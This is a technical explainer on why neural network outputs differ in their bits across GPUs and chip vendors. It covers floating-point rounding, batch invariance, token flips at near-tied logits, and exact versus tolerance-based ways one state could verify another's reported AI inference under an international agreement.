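# Bitwise reproducibility of neural network outputs across different chip vendors

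## Floating-point numbers, reruns and what counts as the same output

A computation is bitwise reproducible when different machines produce results that are identical in every bit. Neural network computations usually are not. The same model, given the same input, produces slightly different numbers on an Nvidia chip than on one from AMD, Huawei or Google, and occasionally the difference is large enough to change the output text. Most users never notice, but these differences interfere with the simplest check two governments could make of each other's use of AI.

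Suppose two states agree on a model that each may run. One of them, the prover, reports that it ran the model on a certain input and got a certain output. The other, the verifier, runs the same model on the same input, which is called a rerun, and compares the outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses the terms "prover" and "verifier" for an agreement between rival nations to restrain AI development. If the two outputs are equal in every bit, the verifier has good reason to believe the report. If they differ in the sixth decimal place, the verifier has to work out whether a different chip or a false report caused the difference.

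Using identical chips on both sides would remove much of the problem, but legal restrictions and distrust make this difficult. US rules bar China from the most powerful American chips and, since November 2026, also restrict renting them through third countries, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Anyone who uses Huawei's Ascend 910 chips risks US penalties under *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) from BIS, the US export-control office, though BIS tolerates obtaining one solely to analyse it. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chips (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*); Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. A jointly run data center would need chips that both sides trust, and developing them might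 take years of collaboration, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

### What the chip computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. In a forward pass, the model turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and starts another pass.

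Nearly all the work inside a forward pass is matrix multiplication. *Hawkeye* (Badash et al., 2026) describes a neural network, at a very high level, as a sequence of matrix multiplications with elementwise functions in between. An elementwise function treats each number separately, for instance by applying a fixed function to it. Each entry in the output of a matrix multiplication is a dot product, which the chip computes by multiplying two lists of numbers pair by pair and adding up the products, often thousands of them. An operation that combines many numbers into one like this is called a reduction, and its reduction order is the order and grouping of the additions.

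Cankaya ran many of the experiments on Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 blocks in series. Each block has an attention part, which computes a token's numbers using those of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The arrays of numbers passed between steps are called tensors. Each step starts from the rounded output of the previous one, so a difference in one early bit can spread through many later steps.

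### How a floating-point number works

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it can hold only some numbers exactly. Floating point divides the bits into three fields: a sign, an exponent that sets the scale as a power of two, and a significand that holds the digits. NVIDIA uses −192 as an example in a white paper on its chips' arithmetic. It equals −1 × 2⁷ × 1.5, so the sign is negative, the exponent is 7 and the significand is 1.5. Except in numbers very close to zero, the significand starts with 1, so the format leaves that 1 out and stores only the fraction after it, which is .5 here.

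The formats in common use for neural networks differ in how they split the bits between range and precision.

| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Gap between 1 and the next number up | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | about 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 0.125 | 448 |
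| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 0.25 | 57,344 |

BF16 is FP32 with the last sixteen bits of the fraction cut off, so it keeps FP32's range but loses most of its precision. This trade suits neural networks well enough that many language models store their weights in BF16. FP16 has finer steps than BF16 but a much smaller range. FP8 comes in two layouts, both coarse. In E5M2, for example, the only numbers from 1 to 2 are 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2.

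The gap between two adjacent floating-point numbers is called a unit in the last place, or ULP. It doubles at each power of two. In BF16, the gap is 1/128 just above 1 and 2 just above 256, so BF16 cannot represent 257.

When the exact result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the chip has to round. The usual rule, round to nearest, picks the closer number, or in a tie the one whose last bit is 0. Nearly all mainstream chips follow the IEEE 754 standard for their ordinary arithmetic. For a given format and rounding rule, the standard determines every bit of the result of addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root and a few other operations. Two chips that follow it therefore give the same bits for the same single addition, even if they come from different vendors. The standard doesn't guarantee this for circuits that multiply whole matrices or for functions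 such as the exponential. A forward pass also involves an enormous number of operations, and the standard leaves it to the programmer to arrange them.

### The order of a sum

In ordinary arithmetic the grouping of a sum makes no difference: (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), and mathematicians say that addition is associative. Floating-point addition isn't. Take a = 256, b = 1 and c = 1, and let the chip round every result to BF16:

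(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

On the first line, adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The tie rounds to 256, whose last bit is 0, so the 1 is lost. The other 1 is lost in the same way. On the second line, the two ones are added first, and their sum is just large enough to raise the result to 258. The error can accumulate. Adding 256 ones to 256 one at a time leaves the total at 256, but summing the ones first gives 512.

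Each step rounded correctly, and any chip that follows the standard would give 256 for the first grouping and 258 for the second. NVIDIA makes the same point with an FP32 example in which two groupings of three numbers differ by one ULP, and adds that any processor with standard FP32 arithmetic would reproduce both answers. This is encouraging for reproducibility, and it suggests that differences between chips come at least as much from which operations they carry out, and in what order, as from the operations themselves.

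Chips from different makers add numbers in different orders. A processor may add from one end of a list to the other, while a GPU may split the list across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the partial sums in whatever pattern suits the hardware. Software also strongly affects the order. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. The vendor's library usually holds many kernels for the same operation and selects one according to the chip and the shape of the matrices.

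Real chips usually keep the running total in FP32 even when the inputs are BF16, so the rounding error in each sum is far smaller than in the example above. These small errors are also very widespread. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven FP32 matrix multiplications through Nvidia's own library on three Nvidia GPUs (an A100, an L40S and an H100), with the same software version on every machine. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three GPUs. Wherever two GPUs differed, between 88 and 99 percent of the numbers in the output differed, though never by more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

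### Determinism, batch invariance and bitwise reproducibility

People use "deterministic" and "reproducible" loosely, which causes a lot of confusion. A computation is deterministic if the same machine, running the same software, gives the same bits every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a test that multiplies two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices of random BF16 numbers on a GPU, then repeats the multiplication a thousand times. Every result is bitwise identical to the first.

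The thousands of threads on a GPU finish in no particular order, but this affects the result only if they add their partial sums to one shared memory location as they arrive, which is called atomic addition. Language models now rarely use it. Cankaya ran a range of open models on Nvidia GPUs without any special determinism setting, and nearly all of them produced identical bits from run to run. The exceptions were some models whose weights had been quantized to small integers. One version of Qwen3-8B gave different numbers on each run with one kernel but the same numbers on each run with another, and Cankaya traced the variation to atomic additions in the first kernel's source code.

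Chatbots can give varying answers to the same prompt even when the software always takes the top-scoring token, mainly because the server processes each request together with a varying number of others. It groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. Ordinary kernels are not batch-invariant, meaning that a request's result can depend on how many other requests share its batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a different batch size changes how a kernel splits up its sums, which changes the order and size of the pieces. Running the identical batch again would return the identical bits, but a user who sends the same prompt twice can't control who else is using the server. Willison (2025) quotes the Thinking Machines post as calling this varying load the primary reason why nearly all such services are nondeterministic,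 including those that run on CPUs or Google's TPUs.

Cankaya measured the effect by holding one request fixed and changing the number of other requests in the batch. The values computed for that request generally changed, but not consistently. While the model was generating text, adjacent batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave the same bits. While it was reading a prompt, the differences shrank as prompts got longer and disappeared above roughly 4,000 tokens. The contents of the other requests never made a difference.

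Bitwise reproducibility also requires different machines to give the same bits for the same computation. This is hardest when the machines come from different vendors. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could recheck any step of the training. Under their definition, a result that differs from the original by even one ULP does not count as reproduced. They also stress that determinism does not guarantee bitwise reproducibility, since a training run can repeat perfectly on its own GPU and still give different numbers on a CPU or another model of GPU.

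Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels remove the variation within a single device, but according to Cooper and colleagues, the kernels' results still depend on the GPU's architecture.

NVIDIA builds the distinction into CUB, a library of basic parallel operations, which offers three settings for adding up an array. The loosest may give a slightly different total on every run. The default gives the same total every time on one GPU, but may give a different one on another. The strictest gives the same total on every NVIDIA GPU by sorting the numbers into a fixed set of size ranges before adding them, and takes 20 to 30 percent longer on large arrays. It covers only reductions and does not extend to other vendors' chips. Vendors do not always use the terms this way. AMD's *Bitwise reproducibility*, a documentation page for one of its libraries, uses that phrase for repeated runs on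 the same device, which is determinism.

When one state reruns another's computation, batch size can affect whether the outputs match, even if every chip involved does the same arithmetic. If the prover handled a request in a batch of 40 and the verifier reruns it alone, kernels that aren't batch-invariant may split the sums differently and produce different bits, even though the prover was honest. Cankaya proposes having the prover record the batch size, which adds one integer per forward pass.

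### Text, logits or every tensor

Two parties who want "the same output" also have to decide which stage of the computation to compare. The final text is the easiest to compare. A small change in the logits changes the text only where it exceeds the decision margin, the gap between the scores of the model's first and second choices of next token. Cooper and colleagues also ran whole models on Nvidia GPUs with LayerCast, an existing method that does all the arithmetic in FP32 but leaves the reduction order to the vendor's library. The logits differed from GPU to GPU, but the tokens agreed most of the time.

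That tolerance is a weakness for a verifier, because the underlying numbers can vary considerably without changing the text. Cankaya worries that a dishonest prover could exploit this to run modified software or slip unreported requests into a batch. Comparing logits leaves much less room for such cheating, because many thousands of numbers have to match at each step instead of one token.

The strictest standard requires every intermediate tensor to match. Cankaya used it to test an emulator, a program that predicts every bit a given chip would produce. For the attention part of one block, on a 4,000-token text, Cankaya compared about 71 million numbers from successive stages and found no differences. When there is a difference, the first tensor that fails to match shows where to look for the cause. But Cankaya considers it infeasible for a prover to store every intermediate tensor for every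 request.

To save storage, the prover can keep a hash of the tensors for each request instead of the tensors themselves. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short string of bits, 256 for SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows how to find two different inputs that share one, so the verifier can recompute the hash and compare. However, similar inputs don't give similar hashes. If a single number in the tensor is off by one ULP, the two hashes look as unrelated as if the prover had run a different model. Hashing therefore works only for results that are equal in every bit, which is a large part of the reason to pursue bitwise reproducibility.

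Cankaya proposes hashing the tensor at the last layer and last token position of a long text, which lets one hash cover a great deal of computation. Attention lets the last position draw on all the earlier ones, and the last layer builds on all the layers below, so a change almost anywhere upstream should alter that tensor. However, rounding can erase a difference as well as create one. In BF16, 256 + 1 and 256 + 0 both come to 256, so later steps can't distinguish them. A real change to the computation seems unlikely to disappear from all of the thousands of numbers in the tensor, but it is possible. The hash also doesn't cover work that never feeds into the tensor. The content of neighboring requests had no detectable effect in Cankaya's measurements, so a hash from one request can hold some evidence of how many others ran beside it, but not of what they were.

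Training suits the method even better, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Donaghy and colleagues publish a hash for every step of their run, and the final hash depends on everything before it. An outsider can replay one step on a single machine and check the result against the published hash. Hashing added about six seconds to each step, and on six machines with eight H100 GPUs each it cut training speed from roughly 217,000 tokens per second to 169,000. Most of this slowdown seems avoidable, because it came from moving data off the GPUs to hash it, and Gensyn plans to hash it on the GPUs instead.

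### Random draws and stray inputs

Most chatbots use the logits to choose the next token partly at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. At any other temperature, the two parties also have to use the same random draws.

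Using the same seed, the number that starts a random number generator, does not guarantee the same random draws across platforms. Each platform has its own generator, so, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, one seed leads to different draws on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU. Even on a single Nvidia GPU, the number that a given lane draws depends on how the software divided up the work. Their solution is a counter-based generator, which computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, so the fifth draw is the same on any machine and in any order of work. On one platform with batch-invariant kernels, a fixed seed can be enough. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for the widely used inference engine vLLM, gives an example in which a model run at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed produces the same outputs at any batch size.

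A verifier can also remove sampling randomness from the comparison. It feeds the model the tokens that the prover reported, one after another, instead of letting the model generate its own, and compares the logits at each position. Cankaya used this technique, called teacher forcing, when comparing generated text across hardware and batch sizes. The verifier can separately use an agreed random number generator to check whether the prover sampled its tokens honestly from those logits.

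The input also has to be the same, which is easy to get wrong. The standard prompt template for Meta's Llama 3.2 models inserts the current date into the text that the model reads. Cooper and colleagues found that when a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs in cases that would otherwise have shown no difference. This looked like a hardware effect, but it went away once they fixed the date.

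## Why close is not the same as identical

A model's logits vary almost continuously, but each token it outputs is a discrete choice. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, however small its lead. A rounding difference in the sixth decimal place between two machines usually doesn't affect that choice, but it occasionally changes the token when the top two logits are nearly equal. Every later step takes that token as input, so the machines then continue different texts, and nothing in the decoding process corrects the difference.

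*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model running in BF16. Two runs of the same question matched word for word up to a certain point. For the next word, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while the other gave "know" 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent. Both runs used greedy decoding, so the first continued with "know" and the second with "have".

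### Margins and shifts

A language model uses the exponential function to convert logits into probabilities. If one token's logit is higher than another's by x, the first token is eˣ times as likely. These differences are measured in nats, and a difference of one nat makes the first token about 2.7 times as likely. In the example, the logit for "know" was 0.125 nats higher than the other token's in one run and very slightly lower in the other, so changing the setup shifted the difference by about 0.125 nats.

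Cooper and colleagues turn this into a measurement. At each position t in the text they compute the decision margin from the two highest logits:

g(t) = ℓ₁(t) − ℓ₂(t)

They then take the difference between the margins that two GPUs, A and B, produce at the same position:

Δ(t) = g_A(t) − g_B(t)

A token can flip only at an exposed position, where this shift is larger than the margin. The count includes only positions before the first flip, because afterwards the two GPUs are processing different texts and their margins are no longer comparable.

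Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered four sets of mathematics and science questions on the A100, L40S and H100 GPUs from the matrix multiplication test, using greedy decoding and 32 requests at a time. In ordinary BF16, the answer text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31 to 100 percent of the problems in a set, with a median of about 85 percent. The first difference came early, on average 65 to 208 tokens into the answer. Repeated runs on a single GPU, which differed only in how the server batched the requests, disagreed at most 25 percent of the time.

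These rates are possible even though the models were confident at nearly every position, because an answer contains many tokens and one close call can be enough to change it. The median margin between the top two tokens was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model. At 4 nats, the top token is about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. But about 1 percent of positions had a margin below 0.1 nats, and about 1 in 10,000 had a margin below 0.001 nats.

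Those two figures point to a regularity. Below about 0.1 nats, the share of positions with a margin smaller than x is roughly proportional to x:

P(g ≤ x) ≈ ρx

Here ρ, the density of close calls, was between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat. There is no gap just above zero, so no shift is small enough to be harmless. A shift ten times smaller exposes one tenth as many positions.

In BF16, the median shift between GPUs was 0.063 nats, well inside the range where near-ties between candidate tokens are common. With LayerCast, which computes in FP32, the median shift was 0.000018 nats between the A100 and the L40S, and 0.000036 nats between either of them and the H100.

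The flips happened where the margin was small, as this account predicts. At the first differing token, the median margin was 0.125 nats in BF16 and between 0.00001 and 0.00007 nats with LayerCast. The BF16 figure is exactly one ULP for a logit between 16 and 32, so many of the BF16 flips may have resulted from a single rounding step in the final scores.

### From one token to a whole answer

The chance that a given token flips follows from the two distributions:

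p = ½ E[P(g < |Δ|)]

The inner probability is the chance that the margin is smaller than a given shift, and E averages it over all the shifts that occur. The factor of one half is there because a shift can widen the favorite's lead as easily as reverse it. If each of L tokens flips with probability p, the chance that the answer diverges somewhere is one minus the chance that every token survives:

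1 − (1 − p)^L

As a rough example, suppose ρ = 0.1 exposed positions per nat and every shift equals the median. In BF16, p is ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or about 0.003. The chance of divergence over 1,000 tokens is then 1 − 0.99685¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 96 percent. With the smaller of the FP32 shifts, p is 0.0000009, and the chance over 1,000 tokens is 0.09 percent.

| Arithmetic and GPU pair | Median shift (nats) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
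|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.063 | 27% | 96% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| FP32, A100 and L40S | 0.000018 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 59% |
| FP32, either one and H100 | 0.000036 | 0.018% | 0.18% | 1.8% | 83% |

The example probably understates the BF16 risk, because it puts the first flip at about 320 tokens on average, later than the forks that occurred. One likely reason is that some shifts are much larger than the median, and these cause more than their share of flips. The full calculation, which uses the measured distributions, tends to overestimate divergence. Across 18 combinations of model, question set and method, with measured divergence from 0.08 to 100 percent, the typical prediction was 1.5 times the measured rate. This is a good fit over three orders of magnitude for a formula that treats margins and shifts as independent.

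Extra precision therefore makes flips rarer but does not eliminate them. With LayerCast, seven of the twelve combinations of model and question set showed no divergence, while the other five diverged at rates of up to 0.51 percent. This hardly matters to someone rereading a chatbot's answer. But if a verifier reruns a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each, the rough calculation gives a better than even chance that at least one will differ even though nobody cheated.

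A verifier who compares hashes of the logits does far worse. With LayerCast, the margins were bitwise identical at only 4.0 percent of positions between the A100 and the L40S, and at 2.3 percent when one of the GPUs was the H100. This is why Cooper and colleagues then wrote kernels, called ReproFuse, that fix the order of additions instead of shrinking the errors.

All three GPUs tested come from Nvidia. The same formulas should hold for two chips from different vendors, but with a different shift, which was not measured.

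### What divergence does to accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues, who developed LayerCast, set out to show that small numerical differences distort the scores researchers use to compare models. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in twelve setups, covering every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). All runs used greedy decoding, so in principle each model should have given the same answers in every setup.

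The largest swings came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the twelve setups was 9 percentage points in BF16, or nearly three problems, and zero in FP32. Its answer lengths varied even more, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens per problem under a limit of 32,768. The two models without a chain of thought wrote much shorter answers to the same problems, and their lengths varied by only 100 to 200 tokens.

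A token is more likely to flip somewhere in a long answer, as the formula predicts. Yuan and colleagues also found that reasoning models often have two leading tokens with nearly equal probabilities. A chain of thought has many points where "wait" and "so" would both fit, and the choice can determine whether the model checks its work for another few thousand tokens.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90 percent of this model's BF16 answers diverged between at least two of the twelve setups, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. FP16 usually fell in between. LayerCast kept the rate below 3.4 percent. Cooper and colleagues found lower rates for LayerCast, perhaps because answers have more chances to differ across twelve setups with varying batch sizes and numbers of GPUs than across three single GPUs.

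Running everything in FP32 takes roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. LayerCast stores most of the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one matrix at a time, just before use, so it needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32. It saves less time, because the chip still has to read the FP32 copy of each matrix.

Despite these swings, a model's answers are about equally good on average across GPUs, even though the texts differ. When Yuan and colleagues randomly sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and averaged the scores, the same model's BF16 accuracy had a standard deviation of less than half a point across setups. Similar average quality is good enough for most users, but it does not help someone check whether a particular text came from the agreed model.

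### An older comparison of AMD, Intel and Nvidia

*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) reports tests of small image classifiers on 75 platforms, 64 using AMD or Intel CPUs and 11 using Nvidia GPUs. The same model and input image gave up to 26 different output vectors across these platforms.

Among the ordinary processors, the differences depended on the vector instructions, which let a chip process several numbers at once. Wider vector units group the additions differently. In a test with two cores per machine, seven generations of Intel processors produced four different outputs, while two generations of AMD processors matched each other. Outputs could therefore differ between successive Intel generations as well as between Intel and AMD. With 32 cores, all but the two oldest Intel generations gave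 the same output. The software had cut the work into pieces too small for the wide vector units, so the newer chips used narrower instructions that they had in common.

On the GPUs, outputs varied mainly because of how the software chose algorithms for convolution, the main operation in these models. Before the first image, it timed several algorithms and kept the fastest for each layer. The algorithms round differently, and small disturbances in timing could change which one was chosen. One Nvidia P100 gave four different outputs in 33 runs of the same model on the same image. No two GPUs shared an output, so the output was enough to identify the GPU. A later study, *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), uses such deviations to recognize the system that served a language model, and shows that even a short question can get different outputs on different systems.

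The predicted label rarely changed despite this variety. An image classifier makes one decision per image, usually with a wide margin, and does not feed the answer back into itself. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to medical images, where a numerical difference is harmless if the margin is large but visible if it changes the leading diagnosis or answer. A language model makes a comparable decision at every token, and each decision depends on all the earlier ones.

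### Accepting results within a tolerance

If correct computations differ slightly between chips, a verifier could accept small differences. Two published methods do this for language models. In both, the verifier feeds the prover's reported text through the model (teacher forcing) and scores how far its own numbers are from the prover's. This is faster than generating the text was, because the model processes all the tokens in a single pass.

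Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, start from the way many servers draw random tokens. The software adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. At temperature T the total for token i is

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

where gᵢ comes from a fixed distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, that makes the draws match the model's probabilities. (This gᵢ has nothing to do with the margin g above.) If prover and verifier share the seed, they add the same random numbers, and only the logits can differ. Their method, Token-DiFR, scores each token by how far the reported token's total falls short of the verifier's highest total. If both sides pick the same token the score is zero. If they differ because of a near-tie, it is small. A token that the verifier's model would hardly have considered gets a large score, which the method caps so that a few outliers don't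 dominate. The verifier then averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this method on three models with up to 30 billion parameters, using A100 and H200 GPUs and about a million tokens per setup. For most honest setups, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly. The method needed at most 300 tokens to reliably detect a model whose weights had been quantized to 4 bits. It needed more tokens to detect subtler changes. When the attention data for earlier tokens (the KV cache) was stored in 8 bits instead of 16, detection typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because more than 95 percent of the tokens still matched.

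A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares numbers computed inside the model instead of output tokens. A layer's output for one token may contain 4,096 numbers, which is too much to send for every token. The provider and the verifier therefore each multiply their copy by the same random matrix, which compresses it to a handful of numbers while roughly preserving distances. The verifier then measures how far apart the results are. This gives evidence even where the tokens agree, and two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization. The method checks the forward pass but not the sampling.

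*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a method from the company Prime Intellect, also looks inside the model. It reports that rounding mostly disturbs small numbers, which often arise when two large ones nearly cancel. Large numbers come out much the same on every chip. *TOPLOC* compared the last layer's output when a text was written with its output when the text was rechecked, at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers. The exponent agreed 99.5 percent of the time among the 128 largest numbers in each output, against 91.5 percent among all 4,096.

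The prover therefore records only the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers, once every 32 tokens, packed into 258 bytes. Unlike a cryptographic hash, this record stays similar when the underlying numbers are similar. The verifier computes its own 128 largest numbers and compares them with the record. For BF16, the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, where the exponents match, the fractions differ by a mean of more than 10 steps or a median of more than 8.

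Ong and colleagues chose these limits after measuring the differences that arise without tampering. At most 20 exponents differed between an A100 and one or two RTX 4090s, which are consumer GPUs also made by Nvidia. Switching to another implementation of attention raised the maximum to 28. At least 67 exponents differed when they secretly added instructions to the prompt, and at least 125 when they swapped in another model. The method made no mistakes in these tests, but the researchers warn that it may reliably tell FP8 from BF16 only when both sides use the same device setup.

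All the controlled tests of both methods used Nvidia GPUs. The closest thing to a cross-vendor comparison is a small audit by Karvonen and colleagues, who sent 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 to each of five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the services, Groq and Cerebras, run models on chips they designed themselves. Groq's answers scored between the BF16 reference and a version with an 8-bit KV cache, both of which ran on Nvidia GPUs, so a non-Nvidia chip can come close to the reference. Cerebras scored further from it, but used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. The researchers didn't control the services' software, so the audit can't isolate the effect of the chips.

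### Sharing the rounding decisions

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a way to turn close training results into identical ones. In the paper's setup, a company trains a model for a client, and an auditor later repeats the training on a different GPU. Both keep hashes of the weights at regular checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they use binary search to find the first checkpoint where the hashes differ, so a judge has to examine only a short stretch of training. This audit works only if honest training gives identical weights on both GPUs.

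Rounding errors first appear in the last bits of a number. One approach is therefore to have both GPUs compute in FP64, which has 52 fraction bits, and round the output of each layer to FP32. This usually removes the difference between the GPUs, but it fails when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Near a boundary, a tiny difference can change the rounded value, just as it can change which token is chosen when two tokens have nearly equal scores. A network rounds an enormous number of values, so there are many chances for this to happen.

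Suppose the coarser format held only whole numbers. The trainer's GPU computes 2.4999 and the auditor's computes 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor does the same and also gets 2. Near a whole number, however, the auditor has to ignore the trainer's rounding direction. If the trainer computes 3.0001 and the auditor 2.9999, both round to 3 unaided, but rounding down would give the auditor 2. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values far enough from the nearest representable number, and marks the rest for the auditor to round unaided.

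Srivastava and colleagues tested rounding with a shared log on three Nvidia GPUs of different generations, an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Every pairing of trainer and auditor ended with identical weights. When they rounded without sharing the log, the weights diverged.

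In their prototype, the trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. After compression, the log took up about 20 megabytes per training step for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50. Almost all of the log was unnecessary, because the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, out of some 90 million logged for GPT-2 and 450 million for ResNet-50. But the trainer can't know in advance which values will matter on someone else's chip. Rounding more coarsely, to 27 bits or fewer, eliminated the need for corrections in these tests, but it may not do so elsewhere.

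Srivastava and colleagues tested their method on models that were tiny by current standards, and it needs fast FP64 arithmetic. It also needs an upper bound on how far two chips' results can differ in any one layer. They set this bound from differences they observed between their GPUs, so a new kind of chip would need new measurements.

### The case for tolerance and the case against it

Tolerance-based checks are much easier to adopt than exact ones. Token-DiFR works with unmodified vLLM and adds no work for the prover beyond using a known seed. TOPLOC adds about a quarter of a millisecond per token. With either method, the prover can keep using fast kernels and add numbers in any order, and neither side has to know how the other's chip does arithmetic. A score also distinguishes a slightly different result from a very different one, which a failed hash comparison cannot do. Karvonen and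 colleagues accept that exact comparison is simpler when everyone uses the same device and software, but they expect statistical checks to remain necessary wherever the hardware varies.

The main difficulty is where to set the threshold between honest and altered runs, because it depends on the pair of chips. In measurements with an H200 as the verifier, the worst 0.1 percent of token scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B started at 4.02 for an honest run on one A100. They started at only 1.80 for a run on an H200 with an 8-bit KV cache, which the verifier was supposed to catch. By that measure, the honest run looked more suspicious than the altered one. The problem did not occur with the smaller Qwen3-8B, where the worst 0.1 percent started at 0.22 and 0.21 for honest A100 and H200 runs, and at 1.33 with the 8-bit cache.

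Capping the scores and averaging over 10,000 tokens separated the 8-bit cache from the pooled honest runs on both GPUs. But for the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard averaged score could detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 only when both sides used the same setup. Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit cache between two H200s, and 7.25 bytes to detect it equally well when the prover used an A100. Software matters as well. Hugging Face's implementation of the larger model differed so much from vLLM's that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their pool of honest runs.

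These gaps arose between two data-center GPUs from one company. Setting a tolerance for a pair such as Huawei's Ascend and Nvidia's H200 would require honest runs on both chips, for each model and each major software version. The verifier may have no trusted Ascend machine to calibrate on, and if it relies on the prover's runs instead, the prover helps set the tolerance used to check its own work.

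False alarms are another problem. Karvonen and colleagues evaluate their detectors at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, at which a verifier that checked 1,000 honest batches would wrongly flag about ten. The verifier could gather more tokens before accusing anyone, but two governments that distrust each other would still be arguing over a statistical threshold.

Finally, any tolerance wide enough to allow for differences between chips also gives a dishonest prover some room to deviate undetected. Exact agreement would remove both that room and the need for a threshold. The two sides could achieve it by making their chips compute the same bits or by emulating each other's chips.

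## Matrix units: arithmetic fixed in each vendor's silicon

Either approach requires knowing exactly what arithmetic the chips do. AI chips do most of a model's arithmetic in matrix units, circuits that multiply two small matrices in one instruction. Nvidia calls them tensor cores, AMD calls them matrix cores, Huawei calls them Cube units, and Google calls the ones in its TPUs MXUs. IEEE 754 does not cover this multiplication instruction. Each unit's rounding method is built into its circuit, so two chips can give different results for the same few numbers even when the software supplies them in the same order.

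### Inside a single instruction

A matrix unit takes three small matrices and computes D = AB + C. For language models, A and B usually contain FP16, BF16 or FP8 numbers, while C and D are in FP32. Each entry of D is a short dot product added to a starting value:

d = c + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ

A language model's dot products are too long for one instruction, so the software computes them a few terms at a time. It passes each instruction's output d to the next instruction as c, where it serves as the running total.

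Under IEEE 754, a chip would round the total after every addition. The circuitry for that is relatively expensive, and neural networks tend to tolerate rounding errors, which is how Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, explain why tensor cores depart from the standard. A tensor core adds a whole block of products at once:

1. It multiplies each pair exactly. An FP16 significand has 11 bits, counting the leading 1, so a product needs at most 22, and the circuit keeps them all.
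2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and c.
3. It shifts all the other numbers to the right until they line up with the one that has this exponent, much as one lines up decimal points before adding a column of figures. The circuit keeps a fixed number of bits after the binary point and drops any that fall off the end.
4. It adds the aligned numbers. They now behave like whole numbers, so the sum is exact and the order makes no difference.
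5. It converts the sum to FP32 by cutting the fraction to 23 bits.

Dropping surplus bits without looking at them is known as truncation, and it always moves a number toward zero.

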